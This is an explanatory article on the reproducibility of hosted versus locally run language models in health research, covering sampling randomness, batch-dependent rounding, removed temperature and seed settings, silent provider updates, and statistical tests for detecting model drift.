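# Reproducibility of proprietary language models in health research, and the case for locally hosted open models

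## How health researchers use language models, and what it means to reproduce their results

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and returns text. Health researchers use these models to extract facts from clinical notes, judge what happened to patients in trials and sort through published papers. They also test the models themselves, usually by asking them medical questions. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues, 2026) found that most of this work relies on commercial models. The companies that own these models can change or withdraw them at any time, so a research group that has kept all its data and code may still be unable to reproduce its own result a year later. Some researchers therefore recommend models that a hospital or university can download and run itself. How much that helps depends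 on what counts as reproducing a result and on which parts of the system produced it.

### What a language model is and how researchers reach one

Binz, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *How should the advancement of large language models affect the practice of science?*, define language models as statistical models of human language that predict the next token of a text. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. For example, "Unreal!" may split into "Un", "real" and "!" (McKinney, Vu and colleagues, 2026, *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare*). Given a user's text, called the prompt, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Software picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the reply, or output, is complete. This choice can involve chance, so the same prompt may produce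 different replies.

The probabilities come from the model's weights, which are billions of numbers that the developer sets by training the model on large amounts of text. Processing a patient's note does not change them. Two laboratories with the same file of weights have the same model, much as they might have the same release of a statistics package. But nobody can tell how the model will classify a given note just by inspecting the weights, so researchers have to run it.

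Researchers use language models through a chat page, through an API or on a local copy. The chat page is the website or phone app that the general public uses. An API (application programming interface) lets a researcher's own code send the requests, so it can submit thousands of notes with identical prompt wording and chosen settings. One setting is temperature, which controls how much chance enters the choice of each token. A chat also carries earlier messages forward, so an answer about one patient can affect the answer about the next. McKinney and colleagues suggest using API calls that each start without earlier messages. Models used through a chat page or an API run on a provider's computers and are called hosted models. Local hosting means that the hospital or research group runs the model on machines it controls.

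A private contract with a cloud company does not make a model local. In *A statistical framework for evaluating the repeatability and reproducibility of large language models*, Shyr, Ren and colleagues (2025) sent the cases of 90 patients with rare diseases to OpenAI models through a secure Microsoft service that their institution had approved. This protected the patients' records, but the model weights remained outside the institution.

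How researchers can use a model depends on what its owner releases. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a scale from models no outsider can use, through chat and API access, to models whose weights, data and code are all public. The owner of a closed model, such as GPT-5, keeps the weights private, while anybody can download the weights of an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama 4 or DeepSeek R1. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) uses a stricter definition, which requires the complete weights, the tokenizer that cuts text into tokens, a full account of the architecture and enough code to compute the model's probabilities for any input. Hosted models can also be open-weight, since companies sell API access to them, but a researcher who buys that access still depends on the seller's computers.

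Developers of fully open models publish the training data and training code as well as the weights. In *MeditronFO*, Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues (2026) classify Med-PaLM and AMIE as proprietary and MedGemma and BioMistral as open-weight, and say that nobody before them had adapted a fully open model, such as Apertus or OLMo, to medicine. A researcher needs only the weights to rerun a classification, but needs the training data to check whether the model had already seen the exam used to test it. Even with the data and code, outsiders have not been able to prove that a training run yields the published weights, because computers round numbers and the order of additions then affects the sum. Gensyn's *OPEN-1B* (2026) presents a model built to remove that obstacle by letting outsiders replay and check every training step, which is more useful for auditing a model than for reproducing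 earlier labels.

### The work that models do in health research

Researchers use language models to turn free-text clinical notes into the structured data a study needs. Sugihara, Milosavljevic and colleagues (2026), in *A review for navigating the trade-offs*, describe the steps involved. The model has to find each mention of a disease or drug, map variant wording to a standard term (so that "lung cancer" becomes "malignant neoplasm of lung"), determine whether the note affirms or denies it, and link related items, such as a tumour and the organ it sits in. Denials are a known source of error, because the notes for a patient who "denies chest pain" and one who reports it contain the same key words. *The potential of Generative Pre-trained Transformer 4 (GPT-4) to analyse medical notes* describes a more direct method, in which researchers asked GPT-4 the same 14 questions about every note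 and two physicians then marked whether they agreed with its answers.

Adjudication means deciding, by fixed criteria, whether a trial participant had the event that the trial counts. In *A large language model for clinical outcome adjudication from telephone follow-up interviews*, Shi, Wu and colleagues (2025) used recordings of calls that staff made to participants a year after they enrolled in a Chinese randomised trial of heart imaging. The team turned 1,046 recordings into text and had models answer five questions about each, including whether the participant had died and whether they had been in hospital. The models could answer "yes", "no", "uncertain" or "not mentioned". The team's own model, built by further training the open-weight Qwen2-7B, agreed with human readers on 93.7% of answers overall but only 82.7% of answers about hospital stays. Much of the shortfall came from participants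 describing routine check-ups in words that sounded like hospital admissions.

Researchers also use models to screen literature. Wolfrath and colleagues used a date-stamped version of GPT-4o to identify, in 61,077 abstracts, any language model that the study had applied to a biomedical task. Two people checked 50 of the extractions and found an average accuracy of 96.2%, but this sample covered fewer than one abstract in a thousand. *An automated approach to improve clinical trial registration* reports that models caught 91% of the trial outcomes that investigators had defined incompletely in a public registry.

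Other studies evaluate the model itself. *Assessing ChatGPT-v4 for Guideline-Concordant Inflammatory Bowel Disease* tested ChatGPT-4 on the same 51 yes-or-no questions at the start of the study, after 15 days and after 180 days.

### The model as instrument and the model as object

McKinney and colleagues use the term "methodologic LLM" for a model that does part of a study's work, as opposed to a model under evaluation. The distinction matters for reproducibility because a study that uses a model as an instrument makes a claim about patients, which can still be tested without that model. Wolfrath and colleagues liken a model's version to the lot number of a drug or the version of an assay kit. If a kit is no longer sold, another laboratory can measure the same substance some other way. Likewise, other researchers can read the interviews themselves, or try another model, and see whether the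 event rate holds up. The greater danger is that the model changes halfway through a study, or between two studies that are later compared, and readers mistake the change for a change in the patients.

When a language model is itself the object of study, the claim is about that model and can only be measured by using it. In *Same Name, Moving Target*, a letter about a meta-analysis of language models in mental health care, Zhang (2026) argued that "GPT-4" referred to several dated versions over the period the review covered. These versions behaved differently, so a pooled estimate mixes several interventions under one label. In *Authors' Reply*, Johnson, Leung and Chan (2026) answered that they had grouped models by the version and test date that each study reported, and that interventions in health reviews are rarely identical anyway. That is fair, but grouping works only where the original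 papers recorded a version. A therapy manual from 2023 is also still available to researchers, while a hosted model from that year may not be.

Some studies have both problems because they use one model to mark another's answers. McKinney and colleagues advise keeping the marking model fixed for the whole study.

### A study of 1,000 interviews

An invented study, loosely based on the Chinese trial, illustrates these distinctions. A research group has transcripts of 1,000 follow-up interviews, one per patient. A model labels each transcript "hospitalised" or "not hospitalised", and the event rate is the share of transcripts labelled "hospitalised". If the model gives that label to 200 patients, the rate is 20%, close to the 20.3% that human readers found in the real interviews.

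Using only two labels is a simplification. Of the 1,024 real interviews in which the question arose, human readers marked 165 as uncertain and 85 as not mentioning the matter, so 24% had no clear answer. A model with only two labels still has to assign one to each of these interviews, and they are probably the most likely to change labels when anything in the system changes.

If the group sends the same transcripts through the same version again that afternoon, with the same settings, the agreement between the two runs is called repeatability. The answer change rate is the share of interviews whose label differs between the runs. If the label changes from "hospitalised" to "not hospitalised" for 15 patients and the opposite way for 15 others, the answer change rate is 3%, but the event rate is still 20%.

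Stability over time is agreement between runs made weeks or months apart under the same model name. Some disagreement will be the ordinary variation also seen between runs on the same afternoon, so a later run means little unless researchers have measured repeatability first. The rest is version drift, a change in the answers caused by changes to the model or the system around it. *Human-anchored longitudinal comparison of generative AI with a bias-calibrated LLM-as-judge* uses a narrower term, "service drift", for changes due to unannounced updates by the provider. Some contributors to the article by Binz and colleagues could no longer reproduce their initial results while revising a paper, and they thought changes on the provider's side were the likely cause.

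Reproducibility is the ability of another team to rerun the same analysis on the same data and get the same result within a stated tolerance. This definition follows the National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019), which uses "replicability" for a new study with newly collected data. A second hospital that interviewed its own 1,000 patients would be attempting a replication. The National Academies expect exact agreement from many computations but accept a range of variation for some. Researchers running the interview study might therefore specify in advance that a rerun's event rate must be within one percentage point of the original and that no more than 2% of labels may differ. The afternoon rerun would meet the requirement for the event rate, but too many of its labels would differ.

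A model can give repeatable and reproducible results without being accurate. For example, a model that always misclassifies check-ups as hospital stays is perfectly repeatable. Shyr and colleagues found no correlation between a model's diagnostic accuracy and either its repeatability or its reproducibility.

### The same words with other meanings

Readers cannot take these terms at face value from one paper to the next. Shyr and colleagues start from draft guidance by the US Food and Drug Administration, which defines repeatability as agreement under the same conditions and reproducibility as agreement under different conditions that the tester specifies in advance. The condition they chose to vary was the prompt. They ran each case 100 times under each of five prompts and converted every answer into a vector, a list of numbers that stands for its meaning. With R runs of one prompt and vectors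 e₁ to e_R, the repeatability score is the average similarity over all pairs of runs:

S = 2 / (R(R − 1)) × Σ cos(eᵣ, eₛ), summed over all pairs with r < s

The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way and −1 for opposite ones, and the researchers rescale S to run from 0 to 1. To measure reproducibility, they average the vectors for each prompt and then compare the five averages.

Dalla Pria, Nelson and Ivanek (2026), in *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash on H5N1*, applied the method to 15 questions about bird flu, running each prompt 30 times. GPT-5 scored higher on reproducibility than on repeatability. The two scores are not directly comparable, because the reproducibility score averages 30 answers before comparing them, which removes much of the chance variation. The higher score therefore does not show that two teams would agree with each other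 better than one team does with itself. Scores of this kind also suit free text better than labels. McKinney and colleagues caution that similarity between vectors can miss a negation, which matters for the interview study because it depends entirely on the word "not".

Some papers use "reproducibility" for what the FDA calls repeatability. *Evaluating Chain-of-Thought reasoning in large language models for thyroid ultrasound interpretation* graded a model "high reproducibility" because it gave identical outputs in three repeated runs. *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models deterministic* (2026) also uses the word for runs of one prompt on one day. In its example, a model checked a document about a blood glucose meter five times. Two runs gave opposite labels, and the other three gave the answer that the matter could not be determined. In computer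 science, the Association for Computing Machinery announced in *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) that it was swapping its definitions of "reproduced" and "replicated", so what a badge means depends on whether the paper came out before or after May 2020.

### Rerunning the model or reanalysing its outputs

Other researchers can check the 20% in two ways. The first is a reanalysis, which needs no model. If the group saved its 1,000 labels, anyone with access to them can recount them, look for a wrong denominator or try another statistical method. The National Academies recommend saving the outputs of any step that involves chance and that nobody can repeat exactly. The second is a rerun, which puts the transcripts through the model again to see whether it produces the same labels. Researchers who have the labels but not the model can confirm that 200 out of 1,000 is 20%, but they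 cannot classify a new interview in the same way. If they can also see the transcripts, they can reread a sample and estimate how often the model was wrong, though privacy rules often prevent this.

### What fixes the result, and who controls it

A rerun can fail to reproduce a result even when the model's weights are identical. Wolfrath and colleagues point out that it also needs the same prompt, settings and required output format. The National Academies ask researchers to report the operating system, hardware and software libraries used for any computation.

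| Component | Role in the interview study | Who controls it with a hosted model | Who controls it with local hosting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers from which the model computes each label | The provider; researchers can at most choose among the versions on offer | Whoever keeps the downloaded file |
| Prompt | The instruction and the transcript | The researchers | The researchers |
| Hidden instructions | Text that goes in ahead of the prompt, out of the user's sight | The provider on a chat page; partly the researchers through an API | The researchers, who can read and edit it |
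| Settings | Temperature, length limit and the like | The provider on a chat page; through an API, the researchers, for those settings on offer | The researchers |
| Serving software | The inference engine, which loads the weights and handles requests | The provider | Whoever runs the machine |
| Hardware | The processors that do the arithmetic | The provider | Whoever owns or rents the machine |

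With a hosted model, the prompt is the only component that researchers fully control. Wolfrath and colleagues warn that a provider may update the weights or redirect requests to a different model without changing the model's name, and that users may see no sign of the change.

The list should also include how the input was prepared, which is easy to forget. Shi and colleagues transcribed their recordings with iFlytek's speech-recognition software before using any language model. In one case, a word that sounded like "dead" led their model to report a death. A group that hosts its own model but buys its transcripts from a commercial service still depends on that service for reproducibility, unless it saves the transcripts.

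Local hosting does not always give researchers control. In many hospitals an IT department maintains the machine, and a routine update to the inference engine could change the model's labels, much as a provider's update could. The researchers can at least ask which version ran on which day and have it restored.

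## Why the same request can return different answers

A researcher who sends a hosted model the same request twice will often get two different answers. Some of the difference is deliberate, because the software picks each token partly at random. The rest comes from rounding in the computer's arithmetic, which can vary even when the researcher turns off the random selection. Both happen without any change to the model, so they can affect two runs made minutes apart.

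### From a prompt to a reply

The software first cuts the prompt into tokens and replaces each one with its number in the model's vocabulary. The model converts these into lists of numbers, which it repeatedly multiplies and adds using its weights. The result is a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a higher score means that the token is a likelier continuation of the text. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, a guide to labelling business texts, use the standard version:

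p(t) = exp(zₜ / T) / Σ exp(zᵤ / T), summed over every token u in the vocabulary

Here zₜ is the score of token t and T is the temperature. The exponential makes every value positive, and dividing by the sum makes the probabilities add up to 1. The software then draws one token at random, so a token with probability 0.27 comes up in about 27 of 100 draws.

In the interview study, suppose that a participant describes a long day of tests on a ward, and the model has to answer "yes" or "no" to whether this was a hospital stay. "No" gets a score of 5, "yes" gets 4, and all other tokens score too low to matter. The temperature determines how often the less likely answer appears:

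| Temperature | Probability of "no" | Probability of "yes" | Chance that two runs disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 62% | 38% | 47% |
| 1 | 73% | 27% | 39% |
| 0.5 | 88% | 12% | 21% |
| 0.2 | 99.3% | 0.7% | 1.3% |

The probability that two runs disagree, with one answering "yes" and the other "no", is 2 × P(yes) × P(no). A study's expected answer change rate is the average of this probability over all its items. Clear interviews add almost nothing to the average, so most of the changes come from a borderline minority. At temperature 1, 76 interviews as unclear as this one would give the 1,000-interview study an answer change rate of 3%, even if the other 924 labels never changed.

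Many APIs offer two more settings that limit which tokens can be drawn. The top_k setting restricts the draw to a fixed number of the most likely tokens, while top_p restricts it to the most likely tokens whose probabilities together reach a chosen total. Both exclude improbable tokens, but when "yes" and "no" are both plausible, the choice between them is still random.

A different token early on can also change the rest of the reply. If one summary of an interview begins "The patient was admitted" and another begins "The patient attended", the two will probably continue differently, because a ward and a length of stay fit the first opening better. A one-word label has few later tokens to change, but reasoning models write a long intermediate text before they answer, and a different token anywhere in that text can lead to a different label.

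### Why temperature zero is not enough

At a temperature of zero the formula would divide by zero, so the software skips it and takes the token with the highest score. This would always give the same reply if the scores were identical in every run, but in practice they vary slightly. The variation is far too small to matter when two scores are a full point apart, as in the example above, but it can change the result when they are nearly tied. If "no" scores 4.0001 and "yes" scores 4.0000, a tiny change can put "yes" ahead in the next run.

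The variation starts with the way computers store numbers. The floating-point format keeps a fixed number of significant digits and drops the rest. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which the AI company published in September 2025, explains this with a format of three digits. The exact sum of 1,230 and 23.4 is 1,253.4, but the computer can store only 1,250. Because rounding can happen at every addition, the order of the additions affects the total:

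(0.1 + 1e20) − 1e20 = 0

0.1 + (1e20 − 1e20) = 0.1

If a computer adds 0.1 to 1e20 (a 1 followed by 20 zeros) and then subtracts 1e20, the result is 0, because it can't store enough digits to keep the 0.1. If it cancels the two large numbers first, the result is 0.1. The rounding errors inside a language model are usually far smaller, but every score depends on a huge number of additions. Even with eight numbers whose exact sum is zero, Thinking Machines got 102 different totals by changing the order of addition, all extremely close to zero.

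Two identical requests should still produce identical scores if the additions always happen in the same order. The order changes depending on how busy the server is. A common explanation is that a graphics processor divides the work among many cores, which finish in an unpredictable order, but Thinking Machines found that this is not what happens when a language model produces a reply. When a test program multiplied the same two matrices on one processor 1,000 times, every result was exactly the same.

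A server collects requests that arrive at about the same time into a batch and processes them together, which makes better use of the processor. With a large batch, each core can add up a whole sum. With a small batch, some cores would have nothing to do, so the software may split one sum among several cores and then add their partial totals. For example, it might add 1,000 numbers in a single sequence when the server is busy and in four groups of 250 when it is quiet. The exact total is the same either way, but the rounding happens at different points. A request's scores therefore depend on how many other requests the server is handling, though not on what those requests contain. In the part of the model that relates each token to earlier ones, the order of addition can also depend on whether the server processes a long prompt whole or in pieces.

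To measure the effect, Thinking Machines sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507, an open-weight model, at temperature zero. It received 80 distinct replies, each 1,000 tokens long, and the most common appeared only 78 times. All the replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, where they give Feynman's birthplace, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". The company then replaced the relevant parts of the serving software with versions that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, after which all 1,000 replies were identical.

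Because the model and the prompt stayed the same, the second result is strong evidence that batch effects caused the variation in the first. Thinking Machines argues that batch effects are also the main cause at nearly all hosted services. That is plausible, although commercial providers control other parts of the system that could add to the variation. The replies in the experiment were identical for the first 102 tokens, so shorter outputs should vary less. At temperature zero, single-word answers should vary much less than page-long ones, unless the model reasons at length first.

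### Seeds, fingerprints and settings that no longer work

Computers generate random draws from a starting number called a seed, and the same seed gives the same series of draws. Some providers let researchers choose the seed, which makes sampling repeatable as long as the probabilities stay the same but does not prevent rounding differences in the scores. In November 2023 OpenAI introduced a seed setting and a system fingerprint, a code returned with each answer that identifies the configuration of the system that produced it. OpenAI promised only a best effort, saying that requests with the same seed, settings and fingerprint should mostly return the same text.

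Dietrich and Hollstein (2025), in *Performance and Reproducibility of Large Language Models in Named Entity Recognition*, tested whether OpenAI's new features made its models reproducible enough for drug safety work. Companies that monitor side effects must follow "good practice" rules, known collectively as GxP, and show that their software works as specified and continues to do so. The two researchers had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 find seven types of medical term in text, and repeated requests to see whether the output stayed the same. Neither model gave reproducible results. According to Sugihara and colleagues, who reviewed the experiments, requests with the same fingerprint sometimes returned different answers, while requests with different fingerprints sometimes returned the same one.

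Answers can differ under the same fingerprint because a fingerprint identifies a configuration, and the server's load, which affects how requests are batched, can change while the configuration stays the same. An answer can also stay the same when the fingerprint changes, since many changes to a system do not affect a particular answer. A fingerprint is still worth saving as a clue that something changed, but a matching fingerprint does not prove that two runs took place under the same conditions.

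The models that Dietrich and Hollstein ran on their own machines, such as Zephyr-7b-beta, were more reproducible. Sugihara and colleagues attribute this to local machines lacking the unpredictable parallel execution found in cloud systems. A local machine that handles one request at a time also has a constant batch size, which would explain the result at least as well. Dietrich and Hollstein concluded that poor reproducibility might limit the use of closed models in regulated settings, but they still recommended using GPT to propose annotations for training a smaller model. Their requirement was strict, and a research group that only wants its event rate to stay within a percentage point could accept variation that would be unacceptable in a GxP system.

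Researchers have less control over newer reasoning models. In *Multimodal GPT-5 for Predicting Poor Functional Outcomes After Intracerebral Hemorrhage*, Matsumoto, Ishihara and colleagues (2026) could set the temperature of GPT-4.1 to zero but could not set that of GPT-5. In *GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user quotes the error they got when requesting a temperature of 0.2: "Only the default (1) value is supported." According to a user's table in another thread, *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, most of OpenAI's reasoning models accept no sampling settings, and GPT-5.2 accepts a temperature only when reasoning is turned off. OpenAI applies the same rule to GPT-5.4, which also provides token probabilities only when reasoning is off. Researchers could use those probabilities to identify labels the model chose by a narrow margin.

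Anthropic has also restricted sampling settings on its newer models. Its *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) warn that requests to Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October 2026, can fail if they set temperature, top_p or top_k. LiteLLM, which makes software for calling many companies' models, documents the same behaviour for temperature and top_p on Claude Fable 5.1, and Anthropic's migration guide says its successor, Fable 5.2, has the same programming interface. The older Claude Sonnet 4.6 still accepts a temperature setting. *Opus 4.7 Breaking Changes, Bedrock GA & Vision Guide* (2026), a blog post for developers, reports that Opus 4.7 rejects any temperature other than the default and that, according to Anthropic, a temperature of zero never guaranteed identical outputs.

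Seeds have become harder to use as well. OpenAI's older Chat Completions API accepts a seed, but its newer Responses API, which Matsumoto and colleagues used for GPT-5, launched without that setting. A protocol that specifies "temperature 0, fixed seed" may therefore fail on a current model. Researchers can keep those settings by choosing an older model or turning reasoning off, where the provider allows it. Otherwise they have to accept that every run involves a random draw and measure how much it changes the results.

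### Repeated runs on medical data

*The Transformative Potential of Large Language Models in Mining Electronic Health Records* (Wals Zurita, Miras del Rio and colleagues, 2025) reports a test close to what many health researchers do.

 

The team took 250 medical histories of cancer patients at a hospital in Seville, all in Spanish, and had date-stamped versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 fill in the same form for each. The form had 13 fixed items, such as diabetes, smoking and kidney disease, and a space for other conditions. The researchers ran the test ten times over ten consecutive days. GPT-4 gave the same result for every condition in all ten runs for 73.6% of the histories (76% in the abstract), and GPT-3.5 did so for 59.2%.

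These percentages understate how stable the models were on any single question, because they count a whole report as unstable if even one answer changed. With GPT-4, 66 of the 250 reports had at least one answer that changed. If each had only one, about 2% of the 3,250 answers to the fixed items were unstable. That might barely affect a study that uses only the diabetes item, but a study that adds up all of a patient's conditions would have an unstable total for as many as a quarter of its patients.

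The unstable answers tended to come from ambiguous text. One report called a patient an active smoker but recorded that the patient had quit a month earlier. GPT-3.5 labelled this patient a smoker in six runs out of ten, while GPT-4 made one error in ten. The same report mentioned mild emphysema but not chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), and GPT-4 recorded COPD as present in five runs and absent in five. The physician who set the reference answers marked it absent because the report did not state it. An even split is the worst case for repeatability because any two runs have about a 50% chance of disagreeing.

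*A critical assessment of using ChatGPT for extracting structured data* reports an earlier test at a temperature of zero. Researchers had the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 extract tumour stage, histological diagnosis and two related items from clinical notes in early April 2023 and again in mid-May. The answers matched in 91.3% of cases, and the researchers judged the model stable overall. That judgement is generous for a study that depends on tumour stage, because almost one answer in eleven could differ on a rerun. However, some of the disagreement may be due to changes the provider made in the six weeks between the runs.

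Newer models still return different answers to the same request. In *Accelerating metadata annotation in collaborative research centers*, Watter, Engel and colleagues (2026) built a system that extracts details such as the organism, tissue and cell line from text about biomedical datasets. They ran six current models from four providers five times each on identical inputs and compared the resulting sets of annotations using the Jaccard index. This index is the number of annotations two sets share divided by the number of distinct annotations across both. If two runs produce ten annotations each and share nine, the index is 9/11, or 0.82. The average over all pairs of runs ranged from 0.784 for the least consistent model to 0.908 for the most consistent.

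The index is strict because every mismatch increases its denominator. For two runs of equal size, a value of 0.784 means that about 88% of the annotations in each run also appear in the other, and 0.908 means about 95%. Watter and colleagues did not fix the temperature or seed in their main system, arguing that this would not have made it deterministic. They cite batch effects, providers that may redirect requests without notice, and the web pages their system reads. Some of these pages contain a session code that changes with every visit and ends up in the prompt, so requests that look identical to the researcher may differ.

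Matsumoto and colleagues measured variation in numerical predictions instead of labels. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 the clinical data and brain scans of 175 patients with bleeding in the brain, and asked for the probability that each patient would be dead or at least moderately disabled at discharge. They ran every case five times and calculated the intraclass correlation coefficient, the share of total variation in predictions that comes from differences between patients rather than between runs. The coefficient was 0.91 for GPT-4.1 at temperature zero and 0.95 for GPT-5, which had no temperature control. The models differ in too many ways for this to show what temperature does, but GPT-5's result shows that a model can be fairly consistent without a temperature control.

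Even with a coefficient of 0.91, predictions for an individual patient can change noticeably. If the predictions had a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, repeated predictions for the same patient would have a standard deviation of about 7.5 points, which could easily move someone across a treatment threshold. Consistency improved to 0.97 for GPT-4.1 and 0.96 for GPT-5 when the researchers added a conventional statistical model's prediction to the prompt, perhaps because the language models then had an estimate to start from.

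### Changes of wording and changes of clinical content

Some differences between runs don't matter to a study. "Queens, New York" and "New York City" are both correct for Feynman's birthplace, because Queens is part of the city. A program that compares the replies letter by letter would count them as different, just as it would count "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction". The COPD answers in Seville differ in meaning, not just wording, because they put the same patient in opposite groups.

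*Stability of a Large Language Model for Data Extraction* (2025), a conference abstract about systematic reviews, found differences in both wording and substance. When the model described a study's design in words, its repeated extractions matched only 50–90% of the time, but they contained the same information in slightly different phrasing. When it extracted numbers, the differences between runs were errors. Counting every mismatch as an error will therefore overstate the problem for text, but dismissing mismatches as rephrasing will miss wrong numbers.

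Restricting a model to fixed labels removes variation in wording, so any remaining difference between answers is a difference in content. In the interview study, a model that could write freely might describe the ambiguous day of tests in ten slightly different ways, all of them accurate. If it can only answer "hospitalised" or "not hospitalised", it may switch between the two. An "uncertain" label could cover such cases, although the model might then switch between "uncertain" and one of the other labels.

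Shyr and colleagues measure both how similar a model's answers are in meaning and how steady its token-generating process is from run to run, which they call internal stability. They tested both measures on questions from the United States Medical Licensing Examination and on real cases from the Undiagnosed Diseases Network, a programme for patients whose illnesses doctors have been unable to identify. The answers varied less for the undiagnosed patients than for the exam questions, even though the patients' cases were harder. The researchers suggest that the complexity of a real patient's presentation may narrow the range of a model's answers.

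The softmax formula helps to explain why consistency did not track accuracy in these tests. A model that assigns a wrong diagnosis a probability of 99% will repeat it in almost every run, while one that assigns the right diagnosis 60% will often give a different answer. In the Seville study the more consistent model was also the more accurate one, with GPT-4 finding 96.8% of the recorded conditions and GPT-3.5 finding 88.2%, but two models are too few to establish a general link. The stroke predictions show more clearly that a consistent model can be inaccurate. GPT-5 was highly consistent from run to run, but its estimates of the risk of a poor outcome tended to be too low.

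## How a hosted model changes while its name stays the same

Random draws and batch effects can change an answer even when the model is unchanged. Over weeks or months, a provider may also alter the model or the system around it and keep the same name. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) call such a change silent if it materially affects what users get and the provider does not disclose it publicly. They examined nine companies that sell access to their own models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. None gave outsiders a way to check that the model answering a request was the one described in its safety reports. An API may return a model name with each answer, but researchers have to trust the provider that the name is accurate.

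### What a provider can change

A hosted model has several layers, and researchers can see or fix more of them through an API than through a chat page.

| Layer | Through a chat page | Through an API |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshot | Hidden; users can at most pick a model family | Researchers can name a snapshot where the provider offers one |
| System prompt | Mostly hidden, and users cannot remove it | Researchers write their own, but cannot rule out additions |
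| Safety filters | Users may see a refusal, but not the filter's version | The same, though filters differ between services |
| Routing between models or servers | Hidden | Hidden |
| Web search and other tools | Partly visible; users can sometimes turn them off | Usually off unless the request turns them on |
| Numerical precision | Hidden | Hidden at most services |
| Serving software | Hidden | Hidden, apart from clues such as OpenAI's fingerprint |

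The snapshot is the easiest layer for researchers to hold constant. All nine providers offer dated or otherwise versioned names through their APIs, but only five document names that researchers can pin to one snapshot, and only two publish a list showing which snapshot each alias currently points to. DeepSeek kept the alias "deepseek-chat" through ten releases in nineteen months. It announced them in its release notes, but a paper that gives only the alias and no dates could refer to any of the ten. An undated name can also identify a fixed snapshot, as Anthropic's names have since the Claude 4.6 generation. Seven of the nine companies also run a chat page, and none of them discloses which snapshot it uses.

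According to *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, most chat pages put hidden, undocumented instructions called a system prompt ahead of the user's message, although Anthropic publishes part of Claude's. Small differences in wording can change a model's output, so a provider can alter a study's results by editing a sentence that the researchers never see. Some chat pages also adapt to a user's past conversations, so two members of a research group could get different answers from their own accounts on the same day.

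Safety filters can differ even when two services run the same snapshot. Abraham and Bucknall report that Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service applies a content filter by default that OpenAI's API does not. This could matter for clinical notes that describe self-harm or sexual assault. If a filter blocks some of these notes, the study loses patients who differ systematically from the rest. If the filter became stricter halfway through the study, the change would look like a fall in the number of cases.

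Providers can also route a request to a different model or server, for example when demand is high. None of the nine providers reports the route in its API responses. Answers can also change when web search is on, because they then depend on what was online that day. A study that only classifies notes can avoid this by leaving search off.

Numerical precision is the number of digits the system uses to store each of the model's weights. Reducing it, known as quantisation, makes a model cheaper to run but can change its answers. Abraham and Bucknall also looked at seven companies that host models, and only Together AI stated the precision of each model it served. It ran OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b in a compact format called MXFP4, while Groq offered the same weights without giving a precision.

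Changes to the serving software can break a study's code as well as alter its answers. In *Automated identification of contextually relevant biomedical entities with grounded LLMs*, Watter, Giuliani and colleagues (2026) extracted terms such as genes and cell lines from kidney research papers. They used models through OpenRouter, a gateway that passes requests on to many providers. OpenRouter's address specified version "v1", but undocumented updates still forced the team to make frequent changes during development. Researchers are much less likely to notice an update that changes a few labels than one that stops their code from working.

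### Faults in 2025

Who is affected by a change to a hosted model depends on how they access it. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne et al., 2026) describes three incidents in 2025 in which the Grok chatbot on the social network X ran with an altered system prompt. Its developer, xAI, attributed them to rogue employees or a bad update. Anyone collecting Grok's answers on X at those times was studying the altered version, but a system prompt written for X does not necessarily apply to researchers who send their own instructions through an API.

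In the other episode, infrastructure bugs at Anthropic made Claude's responses worse for weeks before anyone detected the problem, according to Chauvin and colleagues' summary of the company's account. At the peak, the bugs affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Pinning a snapshot does not protect against this kind of fault, because a request can name the right model and still reach a misconfigured server.

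Such a fault can be hard to spot in a study's results. Suppose it affected 160 of the 1,000 interviews in the invented study and cut accuracy on those from 94% to 80%. Overall accuracy would fall by only about two percentage points, which a spot check of 50 interviews would probably miss. But if the group had processed one trial arm during the fault and the other after it, the error could look like a difference between treatments.

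### Telling a change from ordinary variation

In the lung cancer study in *A critical assessment of using ChatGPT for extracting structured data*, the model's answers matched in 91.3% of cases between April and May 2023. Both runs used a dated snapshot, gpt-3.5-turbo-0301, and the researchers attributed the differences to the way ChatGPT models evolve, even within one version. But the main text reports no repeat on the same day, and drift is hard to measure without that baseline. If two same-day runs had also differed in 8.7% of cases, there would be no sign of drift, whereas if they had differed in only 1%, ordinary variation between runs would not explain most of the disagreement.

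The test is also weak evidence for the study's main findings, because those came from a different model, gpt-3.5-turbo-16k. The test is now dated, but its missing baseline would be just as much of a problem with a current model.

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) uses a statistical test that accounts for ordinary variation in a model's answers. The researcher collects several answers to each prompt from two sources, such as the same API in April and in May, then tests whether answers from different sources differ more than answers from the same source do.

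For example, suppose that the interview group runs one ambiguous interview ten times in each month. The model answers "hospitalised" three times in April and eight times in May. Two answers from April match in 53.3% of possible pairs, and two from May match in 64.4%. An April answer matches a May answer in only 38%. The test combines these averages into a statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy:

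D = (average match within April) + (average match within May) − 2 × (average match between April and May)

D = 0.533 + 0.644 − 2 × 0.38 ≈ 0.42

If nothing has changed, D should be close to zero. To see how large it can get by chance, the group repeatedly divides the 20 answers at random into two sets of ten and recalculates D. About 7% of these random splits give a D of at least 0.42. One interview is therefore only weak evidence of a change, but a similar shift across many interviews would be convincing.

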